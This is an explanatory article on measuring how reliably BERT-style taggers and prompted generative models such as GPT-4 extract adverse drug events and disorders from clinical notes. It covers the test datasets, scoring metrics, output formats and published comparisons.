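# Reliability of large language models in extracting adverse drug events and disorders from clinical text

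## What is extracted from clinical text, and how is it scored?

Clinical information extraction uses software to turn the free text of medical records into structured entries that people can search and count. From a discharge letter or progress note, a program lists the drugs the patient took, the disorders the clinician recorded and any harm a drug caused, known as an adverse drug event (ADE). Early programs relied on hand-written rules and word lists. Later ones were specialised taggers, fairly small language models, usually of the BERT family, that researchers trained on annotated notes to label each word. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried general-purpose generative models such as GPT-4o and Llama, which write their extractions as new text. Judging the reliability of any of these programs requires a definition of a correct entry and a method for scoring wrong ones.

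### Why the narrative and not the coded record

Hospital records have coded fields for diagnoses, prescriptions and allergies that could record an adverse drug event (ADE), but mostly they do not. Jagannatha, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Overview of the First Natural Language Processing Challenge*, point out that diagnosis codes often omit the ADE, and that only the narrative contains the details a reviewer needs to judge cause, such as whether the drug or the symptom came first. Dandala, Joopudi and colleagues (2020), in *Extraction of Information Related to Drug Safety Surveillance*, describe the coded problem and allergy lists as often incomplete. *Generalizability of machine learning methods in detecting adverse drug events* cites a study of 31,531 patients whose clinicians had written about statin side effects in their notes; the structured data held that information for only 9,020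 (28.6%).

The older ways of finding ADEs also have weaknesses. Voluntary reports to regulators may miss up to 90% of events, according to the same work. Expert chart review is the traditional gold standard, but Zitu, Owen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events*, call it labour-intensive and expensive, partly because notes often mention an ADE only briefly and are mainly about other things.

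A harm that the model misses stays in the free text of the note, so the pharmacist does not review it and the hospital's count is too low. If the missing entry is an allergy, the next prescriber cannot weigh the risk of giving the same drug or a related one. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* describes this danger for incomplete allergy records generally. A false extraction takes up a reviewer's time, at the least. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies and noted that tools for spotting drug interactions often combined high sensitivity with many false alarms, which people must then check. If nobody catches a false entry and it reaches the patient's record, it could steer doctors away from a drug that would have worked, as mistaken penicillin-allergy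 labels already do.

### Disorder, symptom, indication, allergy, ADE

An invented note shows how close together these categories sit:

> Lisinopril for hypertension; developed dry cough, switched to losartan. No angioedema. Allergy: penicillin (rash).

Lisinopril and losartan both lower blood pressure. Lisinopril is well known for causing a dry cough. More rarely, it causes angioedema, a more dangerous side effect in which swelling can close the throat.

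A disorder is any disease, symptom or abnormal finding that the note mentions, whatever its cause. Hypertension, dry cough, angioedema and rash all count as mentions, even though the patient did not have angioedema. Some test sets use a standard vocabulary to define disorders. *An analysis of entity normalization evaluation biases in specialized domains* explains that in the ShARe/CLEF collection, a disorder is any stretch of text that maps to a concept in SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary, and belongs to the "Disorder" group of the UMLS, a thesaurus that links medical vocabularies. A symptom is a disorder that the patient feels or reports. Many annotation schemes do not separate symptoms from diseases, because for drug safety the role a disorder plays matters more than its kind. In this note, hypertension is the *indication*, the reason for the prescription, and the cough is the ADE.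 In another patient's note, a cough might be the reason for a prescription, so a list of words cannot sort ADEs from indications.

n2c2, a series of American challenges in clinical language processing, defines an ADE as "an injury resulting from medical intervention related to a drug", a definition it credits to the World Health Organization. An adverse drug *reaction* is narrower, a harmful and unintended response at normal doses. An adverse *event*, as Kim and colleagues define it, is wider than either and covers anything untoward that happens around the time of a drug's use, whether or not the drug caused it. Researchers do not always use these terms strictly, and some exclude parts of their own definition. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026) count drug interactions, misuse and allergic reactions as ADEs but exclude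 harm from wrong doses because they regard it as an error of administration.

Studies also differ on whether the note must state the causal link or the annotator may infer it. Jagannatha and colleagues accepted an ADE only where the text contains a direct linguistic cue tying the harm to the drug, as in "Patient had anaphylaxis after getting penicillin." Katz and colleagues told their annotators, two pharmacy students, to flag an ADE whenever the symptoms and their timing supported one, even if the clinician who wrote the note had not blamed the drug. The lisinopril note falls somewhere between. Its author never blames lisinopril for the cough, but the switch to losartan makes little sense otherwise. Most readers would count it as an ADE, but an annotator who required an explicit cue might not, and a program built to copy that annotator would then be correct to leave it out.

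Drug allergies are the hardest to classify. A drug allergy is an immune reaction to a medicine, so it is a kind of adverse drug reaction, and a penicillin rash was presumably an ADE when it happened. But an allergy entry in a clinical note is history, often unverified and copied from note to note for years. Two studies treated such entries in opposite ways. *High-throughput framework for genetic analyses of adverse drug reactions* counted every patient with a drug in the allergy section as a case, based on entries such as "pcn [rash]". Sankaranarayanapillai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons learned from annotation of VAERS reports on adverse events*, were studying reactions to influenza vaccine and excluded a childhood penicillin allergy as irrelevant history, although it had led to respiratory arrest. Each choice suits the study's purpose, but a program that follows one convention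 will score poorly under the other.

### Finding, linking and coding

Extraction consists of up to three jobs, and published scores often cover only one of them.

Named-entity recognition finds terms in the text and labels each with a type, such as drug or disorder. In the invented note, it should label three drugs (lisinopril, losartan, penicillin) and four disorders (hypertension, dry cough, angioedema, rash).

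Relation extraction then identifies how the entities are related. Three drugs and four disorders make twelve possible pairs. In *Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents*, Murphy, Mishra and colleagues (2025) use models to classify each drug–disorder pair as an ADE, an indication or neither. Lisinopril with hypertension is an indication, lisinopril with dry cough is an ADE, and most of the twelve are neither. The drug and disorder in a pair can be far apart in the text. In MADE 1.0, an American collection by Jagannatha and colleagues, the average distance between an ADE and its drug is 82 characters, but the longest is 3,662, a page or more of text.

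Not every test set divides the work this way. MADE's annotators gave "ADE" as an entity type in its own right, so a tagger has to judge cause at the moment it marks the word. Murphy and colleagues think this leads to avoidable errors and prefer to treat the ADE as a relation between a drug and an ordinary disorder. Either way, mistakes accumulate along the chain. The best systems in the 2018 MADE challenge scored 0.82 out of 1 for entities and 0.86 for relations, but 0.61 when one system had to do both jobs in sequence. (The score is F1, defined below.)

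Mapping to codes, or normalisation, assigns each finding an entry from a standard vocabulary. *Scholarly Influence of the Conference and Labs of the Evaluation Forum* gives the example "80 y/o male with 2 yr h/o GERD". The program first recognises "GERD" as a disorder, then assigns it the code for gastro-oesophageal reflux disease. Drug-safety databases generally use MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Mapping can introduce errors of its own. Patients write things like "legs feeling like jelly", which have no obvious match in the vocabulary. Sankaranarayanapillai and colleagues also warn that similar events from different years can carry different terms, because MedDRA changes twice a year. *Task 1*, by Pradhan, Elhadad and colleagues, reports that in the 2013 ShARe/CLEF evaluation the best F1 for finding disorders was 0.75 and the best accuracy for coding them was 0.59.

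### The test collections

To score a program, researchers need a reference annotation, a handmade list of the correct extractions. Privacy rules make annotated notes scarce, so studies often reuse the same few collections.

The American centre i2b2 and the Department of Veterans Affairs built the **i2b2 2010** dataset from discharge summaries and progress notes. i2b2's *Announcement of Data Release and Call for Participation* (2010) sets three tasks: extract medical problems, tests and treatments; classify what the note asserts about each problem, such as whether it is present or absent; and relate the three types to one another. A symptom the patient denies should therefore still be extracted in the first task, and the denial matters only in the second. One of the three source hospitals later withdrew its data, leaving 170 notes for training and 256 for testing, according to *Combining Contextualized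 Embeddings and Prior Knowledge for Clinical Named Entity Recognition*.

**ShARe/CLEF 2013** labels disorders but not drugs or causes. It contains 298 reports from intensive-care patients, including discharge summaries and radiology, electrocardiogram and echocardiogram reports. Two professional coders marked the disorders and gave them SNOMED CT codes, as *Normalizing acronyms and abbreviations to aid patient understanding of clinical texts* describes.

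**n2c2 2018 Track 2** is a shared task focused on ADEs. Four physician-assistant students and three nurses annotated 505 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Teams could extract entities, identify relations between entities that the organisers supplied, or do both steps themselves. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a natural language processing system using transformer-based models*, count 303 summaries for training and 202 for testing. Of the 16,223 drug mentions in the training set, 864 (5.3%) are linked to an ADE.

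MADE 1.0 contains 1,089 long, detailed notes, but they come from just 21 cancer patients at one Massachusetts hospital. The notes have 1,940 ADE annotations, fewer than two per note, compared with 3,804 for indications and 39,384 for other signs, symptoms and diseases.

The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) is a live database from which researchers draw reports and annotate them to build test sets. Anyone can file a report, including patients and relatives, and usually nobody has verified that the vaccine caused the event. Sankaranarayanapillai and colleagues annotated 50 reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, after influenza vaccination.

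**CADEC** consists of patients' posts on the internet forum AskaPatient, not clinical notes. Karimi, Metke Jimenez and colleagues (2016, *CADEC*) linked its annotations to SNOMED CT and MedDRA. Baroian (2025, *Supervised Fine-Tuning or In-Context Learning?*) counts 1,250 posts about two medicines, diclofenac and Lipitor, with 9,111 annotated entities, of which 6,318 are adverse reactions. The labels "disease" and "symptom" in CADEC refer only to the reason for taking the drug.

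Adverse reactions are easier to find in CADEC's forum posts than in the hospital collections, which matters when comparing scores. They make up about 69% of the entities in CADEC, compared with about 2.5% in MADE, a hospital collection. People who post drug reviews usually want to describe what the drug did to them, while clinicians mention it in passing among dozens of other facts.

The reference annotations are also less reliable than scores reported to two decimal places imply. When five MADE annotators independently marked the same three documents, their agreement beyond chance (Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.628 for entities and 0.424 for relations. Three documents is a tiny sample, but some of what is counted as model error on such data is probably disagreement that two experts would also have had. The VAERS annotators' kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.86 after they compared results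 and rewrote the rules, so at least some of their disagreement came from vague instructions.

### Precision, recall and F1

Scoring begins with three counts. A true positive (TP) is an extraction that the reference contains. A false positive (FP) is an extraction that it does not contain, for whatever reason. A false negative (FN) is a reference entry that the model missed. From these follow:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
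- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision, which clinicians call positive predictive value, is the share of the model's extractions that are correct. Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of the reference annotations that the model found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two and stays close to the lower one. For example, a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, whereas their ordinary average is 0.55. The best ShARe/CLEF system had a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.71, which give its F1 of 0.75. F1 weights precision and recall equally, while a variant, F2, gives recall more weight.

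If a model reads the lisinopril note and returns four ADEs, the task's rule about old allergies determines whether the third is correct.

| Model's extraction | Basis in the note | If old allergies do not count | If they count |
|---|---|---|---|
| lisinopril–cough | cough, then a switch of drug | correct | correct |
| lisinopril–angioedema | the note denies it | wrong | wrong |
| penicillin–rash | allergy entry | wrong | correct |
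| losartan–dizziness | none | wrong | wrong |
| **Precision** | | 1/4 = 0.25 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| **Recall** | | 1/1 = 1.0 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| **F1** | | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The model and its output are the same in both columns, so the change in F1 from 0.40 to 0.67 comes only from the definition. That is a larger difference than many papers report between models. Precision also counts the three possible errors equally, although they differ in kind. The dizziness has no basis in the note, while the angioedema appears there with "No" in front of it.

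F1 also hides whether a model's errors are mostly missed ADEs or false ones. Suppose a more cautious model returns only lisinopril–cough. If old allergies count, it has missed the penicillin rash, so its precision is 1.0, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67, the same as that of the model that returned four ADEs and got two wrong. A drug-safety team would have very different work to do after each model, and only separate figures for precision and recall would show the difference.

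### Matching and averaging

The table counts "cough" as an acceptable answer where the clinician wrote "dry cough". This is acceptable under relaxed matching, which Murphy and colleagues call lenient matching and which requires an overlap of at least one token (roughly, one word). Strict matching requires the same words and the same type. Jagannatha and colleagues used strict matching for MADE because a partial match can change the meaning, as "infarction" does when the note has "myocardial infarction", though this reason is less convincing for "cough" and "dry cough".

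Strict matching counts a near miss as two errors. If the reference entry is "dry cough" and the model extracts "cough", the model gets a false positive for "cough" and a false negative for "dry cough". In the lisinopril example, this lowers the model's score from 0.40 to zero with old allergies excluded, and from 0.67 to 0.33 with them included. The rule particularly affects generative models because they write their answers as new text and may shorten or rephrase the clinician's words, whereas a tagger can only select words already in the note.

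Averaging can also make a system look better than it is. Most test sets have several classes, and there are two ways to combine their scores. A micro average pools every decision, so common classes dominate. A macro average is the mean of the scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In MADE, a tagger that missed every ADE and made no other mistake would have a micro-averaged recall of about 0.975. The challenge's headline score of 0.82 for entities is a micro average, so it is a very weak measure of how well a system extracts ADEs.

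Wu and colleagues report both micro- and macro-averaged F1 for the same task, in which a model decides whether each drug mention in the n2c2 summaries has an associated ADE. BioBERT, a tagger-type model with extra training on biomedical literature, scored 0.965 on the micro average and 0.820 on the macro average. With only two classes, the F1 for the ADE class itself works out to roughly 0.66. A program that answered "no ADE" every time would score about 0.94 on the micro average and 0.49 on the macro average, because only 606 of the 10,575 drug mentions in the test set have an ADE. An ADE score above 0.95 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which average it is.

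Finally, the scorer has to choose what to count. Murphy and colleagues describe a physician who suspects that furosemide, gentamicin or aciclovir has injured a patient's kidneys. The reference lists three drug–disorder pairs for this one clinical event. A model that finds only the gentamicin pair has a recall of 0.33 if each pair counts separately, 1.0 if one pair is enough to identify the event, and 0 if all three are required. Katz and colleagues instead score only whether a note contains an ADE, reasoning that a safety team would act on a flagged note, so a model can score well even if it names the wrong drug.

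## How do taggers and generative models find an entity?

The invented lisinopril note contains the phrase "developed dry cough", and a program that looks for disorders should return "dry cough". A specialised tagger labels those words in the note, while a generative model writes them out as new text. Most of the differences in the errors they can make follow from this.

### A tagger labels every word

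A BERT tagger first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, so the phrase probably becomes three tokens, "developed", "dry" and "cough". A rare word such as "lisinopril" is split into fragments, perhaps "lis", "ino" and "pril". The training labels must match these tokens. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) started with character-level annotations and converted them to match the tokens of each BERT model they trained.

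The network then turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in the transformer models that Murphy and colleagues used). Each layer mixes in information from the words on both sides, so the vector for "dry" here differs from its vector in "dry skin", and the vector for "cough" can reflect the change of drug mentioned after it.

A final layer converts each vector into a probability for every label. Murphy and colleagues used five labels under the begin-inside-outside (BIO) scheme: B-drug, I-drug, B-disorder, I-disorder and O. B marks the first word of an entity, I marks any later word in it, and O marks everything else. The correct labels for the phrase are O, B-disorder, I-disorder.

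Choosing the likeliest label for each word separately can give an impossible result. Suppose the tagger produces these invented probabilities (the drug labels are close to zero and left out):

| Token | O | B-disorder | I-disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| developed | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| dry | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| cough | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The top labels are O, O, I-disorder, so the output continues an entity that never began. Software then has to interpret the faulty sequence, and *iobes* (2020), which describes a library for handling such labels, shows that two scoring programs can extract different entities from the same faulty sequence.

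A conditional random field (CRF) reduces this problem by scoring the whole sequence at once. Lample and colleagues describe the method in *Neural Architectures for Named Entity Recognition* (2016). The score of a label sequence y is

score(y) = Σ P(i, yᵢ) + Σ A(yᵢ, yᵢ₊₁)

where P is the network's score for giving token i the label yᵢ, and A is a learned score for moving from one label to the next. Training should make A high for B-disorder followed by I-disorder, and low for O followed by I-disorder. A standard procedure, the Viterbi algorithm, finds the best-scoring sequence without trying them all.

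Learned scores make an impossible sequence unlikely but do not rule it out. *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named Entity Recognition Taggers* (Lester et al., 2020) rules it out with a mask that gives every illegal move a large negative score. The mask also works on a tagger that has no trained CRF. In the example, it removes O, O, I-disorder. The best remaining sequence is O, B-disorder, I-disorder, with a probability of 0.97 × 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.26, ahead of 0.15 for labelling "cough" alone. The tagger returns "dry cough" along with its position in the note, because the labels are attached to the note's words.

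### Moving the threshold

Probabilities also let the user set a threshold for what the program reports. Suppose a weaker tagger assigns hypertension, angioedema and rash probabilities above 0.8 of being disorders, the heading "Allergy" 0.45, and "dry cough" 0.35. With a threshold of 0.5, it returns three entities, all correct, but misses the cough, so precision is 1.0 and recall is 0.75. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds both the cough and the heading, which raises recall to 1.0 and reduces precision to 0.8.

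Murphy and colleagues measured this trade-off at a later step, in the classifier that decides whether a drug–disorder pair is an ADE. They compared the threshold with the best F1 against the one with the best F2, which favours recall. With their best model, MedRoBERTa.nl, switching to the F2 threshold raised the share of ADEs for which the system found at least one drug–disorder pair from 37% to 60%. They also tested the model on 100 discharge letters from other hospitals. On the 64 letters that recorded no ADE, the switch raised false alarms from about 3 to about 12.

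The paper reports recall on the letters as 0.67 at the F1 threshold and 0.74 at the F2 threshold, and interprets these figures as the share of letters with ADEs that the model detected. They fit better as averages of the recall for letters with an ADE and the recall for letters without one. If so, the reported specificity implies that recall for the ADE letters alone rises from about 0.39 at the F1 threshold to 0.67 at the F2 threshold, while precision falls from about 0.84 to 0.66. The trade-off between recall and precision is therefore much larger than it appears from the published averages. The threshold may not account for all of it, because the team also used F2 to select the trained model.

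Combining several taggers can raise precision but lower recall. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Event Detection*, Prioleau, Aryal and Blackstone trained taggers on the n2c2 discharge summaries. Their best single model, RoBERTa-large, had a precision of 0.62 and a recall of 0.49 on words belonging to ADEs. A majority vote among their models had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.39.

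### A generative model writes an answer

A generative model starts from a prompt that contains the note and an instruction. *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used prompts that described the task and output format, defined each entity type and included rules from the annotators' guidelines. For the lisinopril note, a user might write a short prompt asking the model to copy every disorder exactly and return the results as JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

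The model then computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next piece of the answer. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Epron, Coulet and Alam (2026), in *Analysing Lightweight Large Language Models for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, write the probability of a whole answer y, given the input x, as

P(y | x) = ∏ P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

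Each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. Suppose it has written `{"text": "` and must name a disorder. The most likely next token should be "dry", because the instruction is to extract disorders and the note contains one that starts with that word. But "persistent" and "dizziness" also have some probability, and the calculation doesn't exclude words that are absent from the note.

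A tagger assigns each word of the note one of a handful of labels, while a generative model chooses from its entire vocabulary at every step. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) points out that a generative model has no explicit mechanism for referring to a part of its input. It can only write text that resembles the part it is extracting, which is why hallucinated extractions are possible.

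Researchers have tried many output formats to get around this. The main ones look like this for "developed dry cough":

| Format | Output | How software finds the place |
|---|---|---|
| Marked-up text | `developed <disorder>dry cough</disorder>` | lines the copy up with the note |
| List | `[{"text": "dry cough", "type": "disorder"}]` | searches the note for "dry cough" |
| Character positions | `[{"start": 10, "end": 19, "type": "disorder"}]` | counts characters |
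| BIO labels | `O B-disorder I-disorder` | matches labels to words in order |

Hu and colleagues chose marked-up text, with HTML tags around each entity, because software can easily convert it to BIO labels and compare it with a tagger's output. In *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?*, Obeidat, Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2025) had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B write the BIO labels directly. This preserves each entity's position in the text, but the model has to produce output for every word. On BC5CDR, a collection of biomedical abstracts, Mistral took about 2.1 seconds per test item, compared with 0.03 seconds for BERT taggers.

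### From the answer back to the note

The software must first parse the generative model's answer, which older models often made difficult. In *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, Llama 2 left out brackets and wrote characters that broke the JSON, so the researchers restricted generation to tokens that kept the format valid. In *Comparative analysis of generative LLMs for labeling entities in clinical notes*, del Moral-González, Gómez-Adorno and Ramos-Flores (2025) counted the documents from which they could parse at least one entity. For CodeLlama 7B, this was 99% of documents with a simple dictionary format but only 16% with a more complex JSON format. For an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, the figures were 98% and 99%, respectively. These models date from 2023, and current ones produce valid JSON far more dependably, although it can still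 contain the wrong disorder.

The next step is to find the answer in the note. An exact search fails if the model has changed even one character. Semin and colleagues note that generative models tend to correct typing errors, capital letters and spacing as they copy. In their tests on general text, Llama 3.3 70B wrote "Saint-Gaudens" where the source had "Saint - Gaudens", and an exact search failed. Clinical notes are full of typing errors and odd spacing. Approximate matching recovers many of these cases but may attach an answer to the wrong words. A 2026 study protocol, *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives*, plans to use a separate language model to check whether the extracted words mean the same as the annotated ones.

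Repeated mentions cause another difficulty. If a discharge summary mentions a cough on admission and again after a new drug, the answer "cough" does not show which mention the model extracted, and only the later one may be an ADE. Han and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each combination of label and wording once per sentence, which reduced the number of annotated mentions by about 15%, from 15,119 to 12,919. That is reasonable for listing a patient's disorders, but a program that links each cough to a drug needs the position of each mention.

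Asking the model for character positions works badly. Models process tokens and have no direct count of the characters inside them. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models*, fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on several output formats. On two general-domain collections, the average F1 was 0.92 with bracketed text and 0.54 when the model also had to give character positions. Epron and colleagues saw a steeper fall with two smaller models, from 0.80 for their best list format to 0.13 or less for positions alone. In one forum post, the model seems to have found the right drug but miscounted its position. The word "lipitor" ran from character 32 to 39, and the model answered 30 to 37, which picks out "e lipit".

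Semin and colleagues found that printing position numbers in the input raised F1 on named entities by 24 to 52 percentage points, though other formats still did better overall. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* treats the model's own positions as unreliable and replaces them with approximate matching to the note.

### Listing entities or marking them in the text

Prioleau and Aryal (2025), in *Entity Only vs. Inline Approaches*, compared the two most practical formats on the n2c2 discharge summaries. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, either to list the drugs and ADEs or to copy the text with markers around them. They did not train the model on the task. The prompts contained 0, 1, 5 or 10 worked examples, chosen because they were dense with drugs and ADEs, and the scoring used relaxed matching. The results for ADEs were:

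| Worked examples | List: precision | List: recall | List: F1 | Marked text: precision | Marked text: recall | Marked text: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.067 | 0.407 | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.222 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.378 | 0.063 | 0.018 | 0.163 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.137 | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.213 | 0.066 |
| 10 | 0.026 | 0.188 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.304 | 0.032 |

Listing had the higher F1 every time, and the same was true for drugs, where the best scores were 0.525 for listing and 0.377 for marking. Prioleau and Aryal conclude that listing is better on all metrics, but their table shows higher ADE recall for marking with five and ten examples.

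The more important result is that both formats performed poorly. Even at the best precision, 0.067, about 14 of every 15 reported ADEs were wrong. Prioleau and Aryal attribute part of this to the model repeating entities, since each repeat lowers precision. Worked examples did not help with ADEs, and the prompt without any had the best F1.

Other comparisons favour marking entities in the text. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, bracketed text beat both kinds of list that omitted character positions, although only by about one point of F1 on the general-domain collections. Semin and colleagues, who prompted their models without training them, found marked text the most consistent format across four tasks. In *A Unified Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Framework with Large Language Models* (2025), simple symbols around entities beat HTML tags and JSON on two biomedical collections, but the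 JSON included position numbers, so the result is weak evidence about lists without them.

The way Prioleau and Aryal prepared the text may explain some of the disagreement. They converted it to lower case and removed most punctuation and a set of common words, which left unusual text for a model to copy exactly. If the removed words included "no", as many standard lists do, the model also could not have told when a patient did not have angioedema. Because the study used one small model and precision was so low in both formats, it is weak evidence that listing is better in general.

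### The errors each design allows

A tagger's false positives always consist of words from the note. In *Toward Cross-Hospital Deployment of Natural Language Processing Systems*, a BERT tagger trained to find disease names in Japanese wrongly labelled "tumor markers" and "platelets" as diseases. A reviewer can easily find these words in the note and reject them. A tagger can also cut an entity short or miss it.

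Ordinary BIO labels cannot represent an entity whose words are not adjacent, such as "dry cough" in "dry or productive cough". Epron and colleagues estimate that these split mentions make up roughly 6.5 to 8.5% of the entities in CADEC, a collection of forum posts. A generative model can write "dry cough", though software will not find that exact string in the note. But the two small models that Epron and colleagues fine-tuned did badly on split mentions whatever the format, with F1 at least 0.38 lower than on ordinary mentions.

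A generative model can depart from the text in many more ways than a tagger. del Moral-González and colleagues reproduce the output of Mixtral 8x7B, a 2023 model, for one clinical case under three prompts. The model explained "dysuria" as "painful urination", listed the patient's sub-Saharan origin as a disease, and combined "sweating and fever" into one entity. It also added notes that it had listed each symptom only once although some appeared more often, and that it had included some procedures "for completeness" that might not be specific to the case. Some of these additions might help a human reader, but a scoring program or a hospital database needs the clinician's words, one entity at a time.

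Generative models do not necessarily invent entities often. Zhan and colleagues sorted the errors of a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on news text and found that every entity it extracted appeared in the source. Its false positives were words in the source that the guidelines did not count as entities, or entities labeled with the wrong type. This result comes from one fine-tuned model on short, clean sentences, and a prompted model reading a long discharge summary has more opportunity to invent entities.

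Developers can also restrict the model to words that appear in the input. Semin and colleagues built a method called LogitMatch, which intervenes when the model starts to write the text of an entity. The first token must come from the input, and each later token must continue the same passage or end the quotation. Under this rule, the model could not return "dizziness" from the lisinopril note, but it could still return "angioedema" as an ADE because that word appears there. The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which rules out some commercial services. Checking quotations against the note afterwards does not require that access.

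A tagger labels every token it receives, but a generative model has to write out each entity, and a long list can be cut off because the software stops the model after a set number of tokens. The Japanese case reports that Han and colleagues used have about 35 annotated mentions per sentence, so the answer for one sentence can run to hundreds of tokens. When an answer was cut off, they kept only the complete entries. The missing entities counted against recall even if the model would have found them, and raising the limit improved recall.

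A generative model can use more of the record than a standard BERT tagger. Standard BERT models accept about 512 tokens, so Han and colleagues split longer sentences into windows. Prioleau and colleagues trained on single sentences, cut into overlapping chunks if they exceeded 64 tokens. A tagger that receives only "developed dry cough" can label the cough as a disorder, but it cannot determine whether a drug caused the cough if the prescription and the switch to losartan are in another chunk. Many generative models can take the whole discharge summary in one prompt. Some newer BERT-type models also accept longer texts, so this advantage is shrinking.

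A generative model can also apply a new definition without retraining. If a hospital decides that old allergies count as ADEs, someone can add a sentence to the prompt. A conventional tagger would have to be retrained on newly annotated notes. GLiNER, a BERT-type tagger that Epron and colleagues used for comparison, is an exception because it accepts the names of new entity types in plain language, although a name conveys much less than a page of guidelines.

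Models do not always follow the definition they receive. In one of Epron and colleagues' tests, the instruction asked only for anatomical terms, and the annotators had marked "lung tumors" as one. A small fine-tuned model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, extracted the right words but labelled them as a disease. It made this kind of mistake so often that its recall on the collection was 0.03. Assigning the wrong type was also the most common error of the larger Llama model that Zhan and colleagues examined, accounting for 38% of its errors. They suspect that the model's original training conflicted with the annotators' rules.

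## How do prompted models compare with specialised taggers?

In most published comparisons on clinical text, a specialised tagger trained on annotated notes has a higher F1 than a prompted generative model. The tagger's lead ranges from 0.04 to more than 0.50. In one test, on patients' forum posts, GPT-4o scored well above the taggers. The generative models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, even in papers published in 2026, so the scores do not measure the performance of current models.

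### GPT-4 and a prompt in four layers

In *Improving large language models for clinical named entity recognition via prompt engineering*, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two small collections. MTSamples contains 163 synthetic discharge summaries in which annotators marked medical problems, treatments and tests under the i2b2 2010 guidelines. The other contains 91 VAERS reports annotated for nervous-system adverse events, other adverse events, investigations and procedures. For comparison, the team fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, a BERT model with extra training on clinical notes, using 807 annotated entities from MTSamples and 1,193 from VAERS.

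The researchers built up the prompt in four layers:

1. The baseline names the entity types and tells the model to mark them in the text with HTML tags.
2. Annotation guidelines define each type and add grammatical rules. In the MTSamples prompt, for example, the marked phrase should include articles and possessives.
3. Error-based rules correct mistakes the models made on the training notes. GPT models often marked consultations as tests, so the researchers added a rule against it.
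4. One or five annotated samples, picked at random from the training set, show what a correct answer looks like.

GPT-4's scores under relaxed matching were:

| Prompt | MTSamples: precision | MTSamples: recall | MTSamples: F1 | VAERS: precision | VAERS: recall | VAERS: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.762 | 0.852 | 0.804 | 0.599 | 0.568 | 0.583 |
| + guidelines | 0.752 | 0.919 | 0.827 | 0.743 | 0.593 | 0.660 |
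| + error-based rules | 0.777 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.727 | 0.650 | 0.686 |
| + 1 sample | 0.809 | 0.894 | 0.849 | 0.721 | 0.661 | 0.690 |
| + 5 samples | 0.804 | 0.926 | 0.861 | 0.701 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| *BioClinicalBERT* | 0.915 | 0.887 | 0.901 | 0.846 | 0.761 | 0.802 |

The published paper's abstract gives VAERS baselines of 0.593 for GPT-4 and 0.301 for GPT-3.5, but its results table gives 0.583 and 0.288. The table's figures are probably correct, because they are the harmonic means of the precision and recall printed beside them.

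The guidelines mainly helped GPT-4 find more entities on MTSamples, while on VAERS they mainly stopped it from extracting wrong ones. GPT-3.5 gained more than GPT-4 from the full prompt, especially on VAERS, where its recall rose from 0.187 to 0.626.

With the full prompt, GPT-4 had slightly higher recall than BioClinicalBERT on both collections, and its F1 was lower only because its precision was lower. As estimated from the published rates, about 64 of the roughly 326 entities GPT-4 returned on the MTSamples test set were wrong even under relaxed matching, compared with about 24 of roughly 284 for BioClinicalBERT.

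Both test sets are small. MTSamples has 284 entities, only 35 of them treatments, and VAERS has 514. GPT-4's lead in recall is about 11 entities on MTSamples and 7 on VAERS, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in precision is large enough that chance is a less likely explanation.

Under strict matching, GPT-4 fell much further behind. Its best F1 was 0.593 on MTSamples and 0.542 on VAERS, against 0.785 and 0.668 for BioClinicalBERT. Hu and colleagues also trained a conditional random field, a much older kind of tagger, on simple features such as capital letters and word endings. Its strict F1 scores were 0.584 and 0.525, almost the same as GPT-4's.

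Sample errors suggest why. Both GPT models often had trouble identifying where a phrase begins, for example whether to include "the" in "the study drug" or "another large" in "another large stroke". They had this trouble with articles even though the full prompt said to include them. BioClinicalBERT was trained on hundreds of phrases marked by the annotators and could learn where they placed the boundaries.

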